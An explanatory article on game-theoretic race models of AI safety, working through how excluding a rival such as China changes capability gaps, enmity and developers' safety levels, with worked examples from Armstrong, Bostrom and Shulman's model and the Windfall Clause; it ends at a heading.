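# Race models of AI safety: how excluding a rival changes capability gaps, enmity and safety investment

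## What a race model is and how exclusion enters it

A race model of AI safety is a game-theoretic model in which two or more competitors try to be first to build a powerful AI system and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The competitors may be companies, states or groups of either. Researchers use such models to work out when rivalry leads to carelessness and what might prevent it.

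The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and some people in the AI industry want a wider arrangement in which democracies share their technology with each other and keep China out. A *consortium* is a group that pools its efforts and acts as one competitor. *Exclusion* means keeping a rival out of the consortium and denying it the members' technology or inputs. Defenders of exclusion expect it to make AI development safer, and critics expect the opposite.

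### Two restaurants in one building

Suppose two owners are fitting out restaurants side by side in an old wooden building. Whoever opens first takes the summer's trade. Each owner can have an electrician check the kitchen wiring, which takes a week. Unchecked wiring has a one-in-five chance of starting a fire, and a fire would burn down the whole building. Only the restaurant that opens first runs its kitchen that summer, so only its wiring could start a fire. Suppose also that the owners are equally close to opening. If they make the same choice about the check, each has an even chance of opening first. If only one skips it, that owner opens first.

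The owners are the *players* of this game. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. Here, a summer's trade without a fire is worth 100 and a fire is worth 0. An owner's payoff when the neighbour opens safely depends on *enmity*, which runs from 0 (a rival's safe victory is no worse than winning) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster). At enmity 1, the losing owner goes bankrupt and gets 0 whether or not there is a fire. At enmity 0.3, the neighbour's success brings some customers to the street, and losing without a fire is worth 70. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

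| Owner's choice | Neighbour's choice | Owner's payoff at enmity 1 | Owner's payoff at enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Check | 50 | 85 |
| Skip | Check | 80 | 80 |
| Check | Skip | 0 | 56 |
| Skip | Skip | 40 | 68 |

A player's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. At enmity 1, the best response is always to skip, because skipping gives an owner 80 rather than 50 if the neighbour checks, and 40 rather than 0 if the neighbour skips. So both owners skip and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had checked. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It can arise even if neither owner is reckless by temperament or mistaken about the wiring.

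At enmity 0.3 there are two equilibria, one where both owners check and one where both skip. If both check, an owner who switches to skipping has their payoff fall from 85 to 80. If both skip, an owner who switches to checking has theirs fall from 68 to 56. Which equilibrium comes about depends on what each owner expects the other to do. With these numbers, both owners checking stops being an equilibrium once enmity passes 0.4.

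The precaution a competitor takes is its *safety level*, in most models the probability that its system causes no disaster if it wins. Here it is 1 with the check and 0.8 without. If one owner has a head start, that owner is the *leader*, the other is the *laggard*, and the distance between them is the *capability gap*, or lead. A leader who is ten days ahead can have the wiring checked and still open first whatever the laggard does, but a leader who is only three days ahead and waits for the electrician may lose to a laggard who does not. If the leader papers over the windows, the laggard can't see how far along the leader is and has to act on a *perceived gap*, which may be very different from the real one.

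### Shared disaster and wasted effort

Economists studied races, mostly for patents, long before anyone applied race models to AI. Without the fire, the story is close to a patent race. The owner who comes second has paid for ovens and a lease and gets nothing in return. Society loses effort because two competitors have paid for work that only one of them can profit from. The leader in such a race cares how fast the laggard is moving but has no reason to care how carefully it works.

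A disaster that harms everyone changes this. An owner who skips the wiring check gets the whole gain from opening early, while the neighbour bears part of the risk. Each owner therefore benefits if the other's wiring is safe, and the leader might sensibly pay for the laggard's electrician, which would rarely make sense in a patent race.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, draw the same line between their model and the earlier literature. They list work from the late 1970s and 1980s on how market structure affects the speed of research, how firms leapfrog one another and how laggards lose heart, and note that in none of those models does research create a common risk of disaster. (The model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016 does contain the trade of safety for speed, as a single once-and-for-all choice.)

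In their own game, two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pause) to 1 (race). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the chance per unit of time stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms, including one that held back.

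Until then firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(αA<sub>i</sub> − βA<sub>j</sub>), where A<sub>i</sub> is its own capability and A<sub>j</sub> is its rival's. The parameter β is close to enmity, since it sets how much a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together, so long as nothing goes wrong. As with the restaurants, all-out racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria in a middle range of risk. The firms in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else. Their model is about companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

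### What exclusion changes

Excluding a rival affects the race in these models by changing other parameters, since none of the models has a parameter for exclusion itself. It can change several at once.

Excluding a rival changes the number of separate competitors. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their rules on AI risk. The coalition would admit other countries over time as they met its standards. If its members acted as one, a race among many would become a race between the coalition and China, whereas a coalition that included everyone would leave only one competitor. But the plan leaves each country full authority over its own affairs, so the members might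 keep competing with one another.

Exclusion can also widen the real gap. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not draw on American work. They can do so by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), reusing efficiency gains that others have proven, reading blog posts or stealing secrets. No policy could stop all of this, so the longer figure is better read as an upper limit on the gap that exclusion could produce. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) is more optimistic, suggesting that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, and its paper acknowledges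 that estimates of the present lead are uncertain.

Besides being behind, the excluded party has fewer resources. In the restaurant story, the gap is the number of days' work left to do, and resources are the number of workmen. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Anthropic cites an estimate of roughly eleven to one if the United States tightens its restrictions, and an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A laggard short of chips moves more slowly but also has fewer resources for safety research, and a race model is needed to work out which effect matters more.

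Exclusion may also make it harder for rivals to judge each other's AI capabilities, by cutting the trade and professional contacts through which each side learns what the other is doing. These capabilities are already hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers already seem to be withholding their best models from publication, though Anthropic does not attribute this to the controls. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, secrecy makes it more tempting to break a pattern of mutual restraint, because a firm whose progress stays hidden for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

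Finally, exclusion may raise enmity. When Amodei called in September 2026 for slower AI development, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A newspaper's reaction is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would sacrifice to avoid losing. Still, exclusion could plausibly raise enmity, because a country has more to fear from a winner it expects to use victory against it. The leader's enmity may already be high before exclusion. Amodei fears that AI in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party could lead to a worldwide dictatorship, and someone who believes that must see a Chinese victory as close to a disaster even if no accident occurs.

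### Two claims about shutting China out

The argument that excluding a rival improves safety may be called the *buffer claim*. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that democracies should slow the autocracies down by denying them chips and the machines that make chips. That would give democracies "a buffer that they can 'spend' on building powerful AI more carefully", while they still move fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably. Companies inside the democracies would go on competing, under a common framework of law and industry standards. Amodei expects the buffer to last no more than a few years, because China will eventually build its own chips.

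Amodei had defended the same controls a year earlier on other grounds. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued that the supply of chips would decide whether the world became "bipolar", with very powerful AI in both China and the United States, or "unipolar", with it only in the United States and its allies. His aim was to keep China from military dominance, and he thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. The buffer claim relies on a different use of a lead, and holds only if the leader spends some months on testing that it could have spent pulling further ahead.

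In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for safety work. He adds that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead. But he accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Anthropic warns in its policy paper that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models before taking prudent precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

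The opposing view, the *provocation claim*, is that trying to secure such a lead brings on the careless race it was meant to avoid. Rendall and his co-authors argue that trying to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) carries three dangers: a rival may pull ahead, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the systems it builds. The last danger concerns safety, because they expect a race to the bottom in safety practices and in the rules that govern them. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States would do better to improve safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a contest.

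They argue against racing in general. Their argument counts against exclusion only if Chinese leaders read the denial of chips as a bid for dominance, decide that they must not lose, and let their developers cut corners to catch up. American developers might then cut corners in response. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argues against exclusion itself, a strategy he says Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call the "entente". He considers it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the Americans obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants.

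The two camps agree that a close race is bad for safety, but disagree about whether China is already racing. Amodei expects authoritarian countries to keep going whatever democracies do, in which case exclusion would provoke little further racing. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China's present intentions, it could provoke a good deal. It is hard to tell from the available facts which view is right. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. This may be a settled habit, which would make a Chinese victory dangerous under any policy, or it may partly reflect the pressure on developers who are behind, since the American chip controls date from 2022.

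Nor does one claim have to be false for the other to be true. The buffer claim is mainly about the leader's safety level and the provocation claim mainly about the laggard's, and exclusion could raise the one while lowering the other. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the overall risk is

(1 − p)(1 − s<sub>L</sub>) + p(1 − s<sub>F</sub>),

where p is the laggard's chance of winning and s<sub>L</sub> and s<sub>F</sub> are the safety levels of leader and laggard. Suppose both levels start at 0.8, so that the risk is 20% whoever wins, and exclusion then lifts the leader's to 0.95 and pushes the laggard's down to 0.5. If the laggard has one chance in ten of winning, the risk falls to 9.5%. At four chances in ten it rises to 23%, and the break-even point is one in three. A good deal therefore hangs on *decisiveness*, the degree to which a small lead in performance raises the probability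 of winning.

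## A one-shot race: how the lead and enmity set the leader's safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the race as a single choice, made by all teams at the same time, of how much safety to give up for speed. The paper was first a report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models use its rules, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

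### The rules

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Losing teams cause no disasters.

A team that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity is therefore what a team loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. It can be low because the rival is friendly or because the disaster would be appalling. (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses separate parameters for the winner's advantage and the harm from uncontrolled AI.) Rendall and colleagues fear that officials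 might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which would be high enmity in this model.

Safety lowers a team's score, but no team wants to win with none. *Superintelligence 28*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that a team spending nothing on safety is trying to take over a world worth nothing, and would often do better to accept a lower chance of winning a more valuable one.

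The number µ sets how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 0.5, even the least able team can beat a most able team that takes full precautions, by taking none itself. At µ = 4, skipping all precautions makes up for only a quarter of the ability gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Armstrong and his co-authors think policy can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders might favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

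### When every team can see the gap

We first assume that all capabilities are public. Only the top two teams matter, because a team further back would have to give up even more safety to win. Δ is the capability gap between the leader and the laggard, and s<sub>L</sub> and s<sub>F</sub> are their safety levels.

To overtake, the laggard needs the higher score, which means that s<sub>F</sub> must be below s<sub>L</sub> − Δ. It has no reason to go lower than necessary, so it would choose a level just under that and get a payoff of about s<sub>L</sub> − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s<sub>L</sub>. The laggard prefers to lose when

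(1 − e)s<sub>L</sub> ≥ s<sub>L</sub> − Δ, that is, when s<sub>L</sub> ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore wins if its safety level is at most Δ/e, but above that level the laggard is willing to overtake. Since the leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, it chooses exactly Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Losing gives it the same payoff, half of 0.4. If the lead grows to 0.5, the leader can be fully safe. If instead enmity rises to 1 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

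The leader's carelessness discourages the laggard from racing. To overtake, the laggard must always take Δ more risk than the leader. Its gain from winning rather than losing is e times the leader's safety level, so the gain shrinks as the leader becomes less safe. A leader with a small lead therefore keeps the laggard from racing by taking enough risk that winning would not justify the added danger.

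The leader also gives up its entire lead for safety until it reaches full safety. In the example, both teams end up with the same score, and the leader wins only because ties go to the leader. Armstrong and his co-authors don't mention ties, but *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a student draft by Currie (2026) that borrows their race, states this rule. Currie replaces the fixed prize with economic growth, most of which goes to the winner. The leader still always wins, and a longer lead still makes it more cautious, but the benefit follows an S-curve. Adding to a very small lead barely helps, adding to a moderate one helps a great deal, and beyond a certain point a longer lead changes nothing.

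### A threat that the laggard never carries out

Under public information the laggard always loses, but its plans still affect how careful the leader is. If the laggard planned to be very careful, the leader could be more careful too and still win. The leader limits its safety to Δ/e because the laggard is prepared to take less care to go faster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the laggard's planned safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e when the gap, Δ, is smaller than the enmity, e. This is always below the leader's level, and it falls to 0 at enmity 1. A laggard that sees losing as no better than a disaster therefore plans to take no precautions, and would certainly cause a disaster if it won. But it doesn't win, so its carelessness adds nothing to the risk directly. All the harm comes through the leader, which has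 to be less safe than it would like, so an observer who measured only the laggard's safety practices would misjudge where the danger lay.

The game also has other equilibria. If the laggard planned to take even fewer precautions, the leader would have to lower its own safety to match, and could end up anywhere between Δ and Δ/e (between 0.2 and 0.4 in the example). But the laggard's plan would be a bluff, because it would regret winning. It would have got a higher payoff by losing to a leader only slightly safer than expected. Emery-Xu and his co-authors avoid the problem by letting luck affect who wins. Their game has a single equilibrium, and as the effect of luck shrinks, safety approaches Δ/e for the leader and (1 − e)Δ/e for the laggard.

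### The average risk

These results are for a known gap. To judge the danger before knowing how strong the teams will be, one has to average over all the gaps that might turn up. If n points fall at random on a line of length µ, they cut it into n + 1 pieces with an average length of µ/(n + 1), and the gap between the top two teams is one of the pieces. When µ is below e, no gap is wide enough for full safety, so the leader's average safety is the average gap divided by e. The probability of disaster is then

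1 − µ/(e(n + 1)).

With two teams, enmity 0.5 and µ just under 0.5, the risk is about 67%. When µ is larger than e, some gaps are wider than the leader needs, and the excess adds no safety, so (µ − e)<sup>n+1</sup>/(e(n + 1)µ<sup>n</sup>) has to be added to the risk. Still with two teams and enmity 0.5, the total at µ = 1 is 42%.

More enmity always raises this risk. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims, several of which are the opposite of excluding a rival.

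Another approach is the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits. The firms then compete for a smaller prize, and the loser gets some benefit from the winner's donations. If they pledge half the prize to causes that every firm values as highly as its own profits, the effect in the model is the same as halving enmity, and the leader's safety in the example above rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If they value the donations only 80% as highly as their own profits, it rises to 0.72. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds that firms often gain by joining, and more often when the race is more dangerous. It also acknowledges that a firm that won such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal action to make it pay.

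### When teams know only their own capability

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It can no longer react to the gap, so its safety depends only on x. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a rule s(x) that every team would be content to follow if the others did.

Under such a rule a more capable team always has a higher score, so a team wins if all its rivals have capabilities below x. This happens with probability (x/µ)<sup>n−1</sup>. Consider what a team gains and loses by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

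- It loses ε times its chance of winning, because in the races it would have won anyway it now runs a little more risk.
- It gains by beating rivals slightly more capable than itself. Such a rival has almost the same safety level, so winning instead of losing is worth e × s(x).

How many rivals it overtakes depends on how closely their scores are packed. Scores rise with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of the rule, so the change moves the team past rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable than itself. That increases its chance of winning by (n − 1)x<sup>n−2</sup>/µ<sup>n−1</sup> times this distance. Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling leaves

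e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

In the solution, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With two teams and enmity 0.5, a team with capability 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with capability 0.9 chooses 0.6. Weaker teams take more risk because cutting safety hurts a team only when it wins, and a weak team seldom does.

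The danger is different when information is private, meaning each team knows only its own capability. If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.88, the winner's safety is 0.6 with private information but only 0.04 if they know each other's capabilities. With capabilities of 0.3 and 0.02, private information lowers the winner's safety from 0.56 to 0.2, because the leader doesn't know how far ahead it is. A careless team can win under private information, but only if all its rivals are even weaker.

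### When teams don't even know their own

In the last case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the actual state of AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

When teams have no information about capabilities, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Lowering safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es, so the gain is εes/µ. The loss is ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and once µ reaches en, every team chooses full safety.

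The following table gives the probability of disaster at enmity 0.5, worked out from the formulas for all three cases.

| µ | Two teams: no information | Two teams: private | Two teams: public | Five teams: no information | Five teams: private | Five teams: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% | 20% | 44% | 45% |
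| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In every case, teams are safest when they don't know whether they are strong or weak. Such a team can't tell whether it would gain by cutting safety, so it behaves like an average team. Armstrong and his co-authors call this an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information does harm.

Whether public or private information is safer depends on µ. When µ is below e, public information is safer at any enmity below 1, and the two are equally safe at enmity 1. When µ is large, private information is safer. With two teams and enmity 0.5, the order changes at a µ of about 1.7. At high µ, private information leads to risky behaviour only if the winner is weak. This requires all n teams to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µ<sup>n</sup>. Public information leads to risky behaviour whenever the top two teams are close, however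 strong they are, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Later work on information has shown that the ranking also depends on the best score always winning.

### Why an extra team can lower the risk

Under public information, adding teams always increases the danger, because with more teams spread over the same range of capability, the leader's average gap shrinks. With no information, adding teams also increases the danger until µ is large enough for full safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

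With private information, by contrast, adding a team can raise or lower the risk. It makes every team less careful at a given capability, because en − e + 1 grows with n. But it also tends to make the winner more capable, and more capable teams are safer. At µ = 2 the first effect is stronger, so going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. At µ = 4 the second is slightly stronger, and the risk falls from 4.7% to 4.0%. The two effects balance at a µ of about 3.8.

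Under private information, going from two teams to three lowers the risk if enmity is below 1/7, even when µ is very small. Teams that hardly mind losing barely react to a new competitor, while the best of three teams is still likely to be more capable than the best of two. This follows from Armstrong and his co-authors' own formula, although they say that an extra team will certainly increase the risk at low µ. The correction is minor, since few people worry about races between rivals with so little enmity.

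### How much depends on the assumptions

The rule that the highest score always wins does a lot of the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption, because it means that the teams understand the research process perfectly. In their version, a team with score k<sub>i</sub> beats a rival with score k<sub>j</sub> with probability

exp(mk<sub>i</sub>)/(exp(mk<sub>i</sub>) + exp(mk<sub>j</sub>)),

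where m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit it turns into the original model. At m = 10, a team whose score is 0.1 ahead wins about 73% of the time.

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a decisiveness of 10 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to about 0.53 and the laggard's from 0.2 to about 0.41. Both teams are more careful because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. The laggard now wins 31% of the time instead of never, but the overall risk still falls from 60% to 51%. Luck makes the most difference when the teams are level. In the original model, two equal teams that can see each other drop all precautions, but with this much luck they choose a safety level of 0.4. The claim that the laggard never wins therefore applies only to an extreme case, while the claim that a larger lead makes the leader safer still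 holds in this example.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety counts relative to the winner's.

The assumption that both teams have equal enmity matters less than it might seem when information is public. If their enmities differ, the e in Δ/e is the laggard's, because enmity affects the result only through the laggard's choice between overtaking and losing. The leader's enmity has no effect because the leader would rather win at that safety level than lose, whatever it thinks of its rival. A government that is ahead and dreads its rival's victory is therefore no more careless than one that doesn't, provided that the rival doesn't much mind losing. If luck or secrecy is involved, the leader's own enmity matters too.

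Armstrong and his co-authors leave aside enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Under public information, extending the model to such teams changes nothing. At enmity 1 the laggard already plans to take no precautions, so it can't gain any more speed, and the leader can always keep a safety level equal to its lead. Under private information, safety keeps falling as enmity rises. Neither version covers sabotage or other actions such a team might take outside the race.

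Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts the model's basic assumption that developers trade safety for speed. He thinks the model is probably too simple to fit reality well and is mainly useful for testing assumptions and prompting richer models. Customers might reward careful firms, and AI that works closely with people over long periods might need to be safe to work well. A reader replied that such cases need no intervention, and that policy should concentrate on cases where incentives discourage safety. That is a fair reason to study the trade-off, but it doesn't show how much safety slows development. If the slowdown is smaller than the model assumes, a team with a given lead can take more precautions without falling behind.

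In this model, capability is fixed before the race begins, so the leader can't use its lead to get further ahead. Winning by a wide margin is also worth no more than winning narrowly, which leaves safety as the only use for the lead. Amodei's buffer claim has to establish that a leader will use its lead for safety. Because the model assumes this, it can't be evidence that a real leader would.

Finally, each team moves only once. Armstrong and his co-authors describe the equilibrium as the result of teams repeatedly trimming their precautions a little in response to one another, but a laggard in their game cannot wait, catch up or strike a deal. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain knowledge by chance over many periods and decide in each whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. When enmity is moderate or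 the laggard is far behind, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it takes safety risks to try to win, and the danger to both sides falls if it catches up.

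## What shutting out a rival does in the one-shot race

Armstrong and colleagues did not model exclusion, but if we assume how much it changes the capability gap and enmity, we can use their formulas to calculate its effect on safety. The examples below are new calculations from those formulas, not results from their paper, and the starting numbers are only illustrations.

### A wider gap against greater enmity

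If every team can see the capability gap Δ, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the laggard's enmity. Excluding a rival therefore makes the leader safer only if the gap grows by a larger proportion than the laggard's enmity. If both grow by half, the leader's safety doesn't change. Exclusion is more likely to raise the laggard's enmity than any other team's.

The laggard's planned safety, (1 − e)Δ/e, equals Δ/e − Δ, which is Δ less than the leader's. The laggard also has Δ less capability, so their scores are equal and the leader can't take more precautions without losing.

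Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5 before exclusion.

| What exclusion does | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's planned safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Widens the gap only | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Widens the gap a lot, raises enmity | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Widens the gap a little, raises enmity a lot | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

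If shutting out a rival widens only the gap, both teams become safer. If the gap grows by two thirds, to 0.5, and enmity by half, to 0.75, the leader becomes a little safer but the laggard plans to be much more reckless, so the buffer claim and the provocation claim are both true. If the gap grows by a third, to 0.4, and enmity by four fifths, to 0.9, both teams take fewer precautions than before.

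Widening the capability gap offsets the effect of greater enmity on safety less easily for the laggard than for the leader. As long as the leader is short of full safety, the laggard's planned safety level can't exceed 1 − e, where e is enmity. So once enmity passes 0.7, no widening of the gap can bring the laggard back to 0.30. If the gap grows as large as enmity, the leader is fully safe whatever the laggard plans.

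The harm enmity can do to the leader's safety is also limited, because enmity can't rise above 1. From 0.5 it can at most double, so a gap that more than doubles makes the leader safer however hostile the laggard becomes. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese developers would be roughly twice as far behind if they could not draw on American work. If capability gaps are proportional to the lag in months, that would be about enough at a starting enmity of 0.5. But the gap would at most double, and a smaller increase might not be enough. If enmity starts at 0.8, a gap that grows by more than a quarter is always enough. Exclusion is therefore less of a gamble against a rival that is already hostile, which is one reason why the dispute over China's present intentions matters so much.

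### When a reckless laggard can win

Because the laggard never wins in these cases, the risk is 40% before exclusion and 33% after it, with a capability gap of 0.5 and enmity of 0.75.

The result changes under the rule that Emery-Xu and his co-authors use, which lets luck affect who wins. At a decisiveness of 10, the same exclusion raises the risk from 41% to 44%. The laggard's chance of winning falls from 24% to 18%, but its safety level falls from 0.45 to 0.28. The leader's safety also falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63, because losing to a careless and hostile rival would be worse, so the leader has more reason to hurry. Even if only the laggard's enmity rises, the risk goes up to 42%.

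Luck doesn't reverse the other two cases. If exclusion only widens the gap to 0.45, the risk falls to 22%. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.9, the risk rises to 61%. So only the mixed case, with a safer leader and a more reckless laggard, depends on whether the laggard can win.

### Four teams merge against a fifth

Exclusion can also mean that several teams join forces and leave one out. Suppose five teams have capabilities spread at random between 0 and 0.3, and enmity is 0.4. The average gap between the top two is 0.05, so the average risk of disaster is 1 − 0.05/0.4, or 87.5%.

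If four of the teams merge, the consortium is assumed to be as capable as its best member. With capability measured as a fraction of the range, a consortium at m is on average m² − m + 1/2 away from a team placed at random. For the best of four teams, m averages 4/5 and m² averages 2/3, so the average gap is 11/30 of the range, or 0.11. The risk falls to 72.5%. If the merger also raises enmity, the risk falls by less, and at an enmity of 0.88 it does not fall at all.

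All of this gain comes from ending competition among the members. In three cases out of five, the two most capable teams are both inside the consortium. Once they stop racing each other, the relevant gap is between the consortium and the outsider, which averages 0.15, and the risk is 62.5%. In one case out of five the excluded team is the runner-up, and in one out of five it is the most capable and wins. In both cases the risk stays at 87.5%, because the top two teams are still rivals.

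Allies who shut out the fifth team but keep competing with one another would gain very little. Even if exclusion removed that team from the race entirely, the average gap between the best two of the remaining four would be only 0.06, and the risk would be 85%. This is a problem for Amodei's proposal, because in this model keeping China further behind would change little unless common rules stop companies in the democracies from cutting corners to compete with each other.

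A consortium that admits everyone has no rival to beat, so it takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero. Armstrong and his co-authors consider encouraging groups to merge the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But the zero risk depends on their assumption that teams give up safety only to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds a second reason to give up safety, which is that developers want their profits sooner. In its scenario, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common rule that sets their pace to maximize their joint payoff still leaves about 6%.

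### Sharing the winner's gains

A consortium that wants a wider capability gap without the extra enmity could try to make losing less bad for the rival it shuts out. The Windfall Clause affects enmity, though it was not designed for this purpose.

Bova and colleagues add the clause to the one-shot race with two numbers. The pledge, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, w, is how bad a competitor considers the donations to be, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If there is no disaster, the winner's payoff falls from 1 to 1 − τw. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w), because it values the part that the winner keeps at 1 − e and the donated part at 1 − w. Losing now costs a smaller fraction of what winning is worth, and the competitors behave as if enmity were

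e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

In the case with a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety was 0.44. If donation enmity is 0.3, a pledge of 64% lowers effective enmity to 0.4, and the leader becomes fully safe. It gives up most of the prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.81 because there is no longer a risk of disaster and it values the donations fairly highly.

According to Bova and his co-authors, when capabilities are known, the leader's preferred clause is the smallest pledge that brings full safety, if the donation enmity w is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the leader's safety without the clause. A leader whose safety would otherwise be 0.44 would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.69, and one at 0.90 only up to 0.53. The leader will therefore tolerate causes it likes less when the race is more dangerous.

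The original proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggests much smaller pledges on a sliding scale. A firm would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a firm with profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits. Even if both teams valued the donations as highly as their own profits, a pledge of that size would raise the leader's safety only from 0.44 to 0.49. O'Keefe and his colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality, and they wanted signatories to remain competitive with firms that didn't sign, which is a reason to keep pledges modest.

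### Could it compensate the excluded rival?

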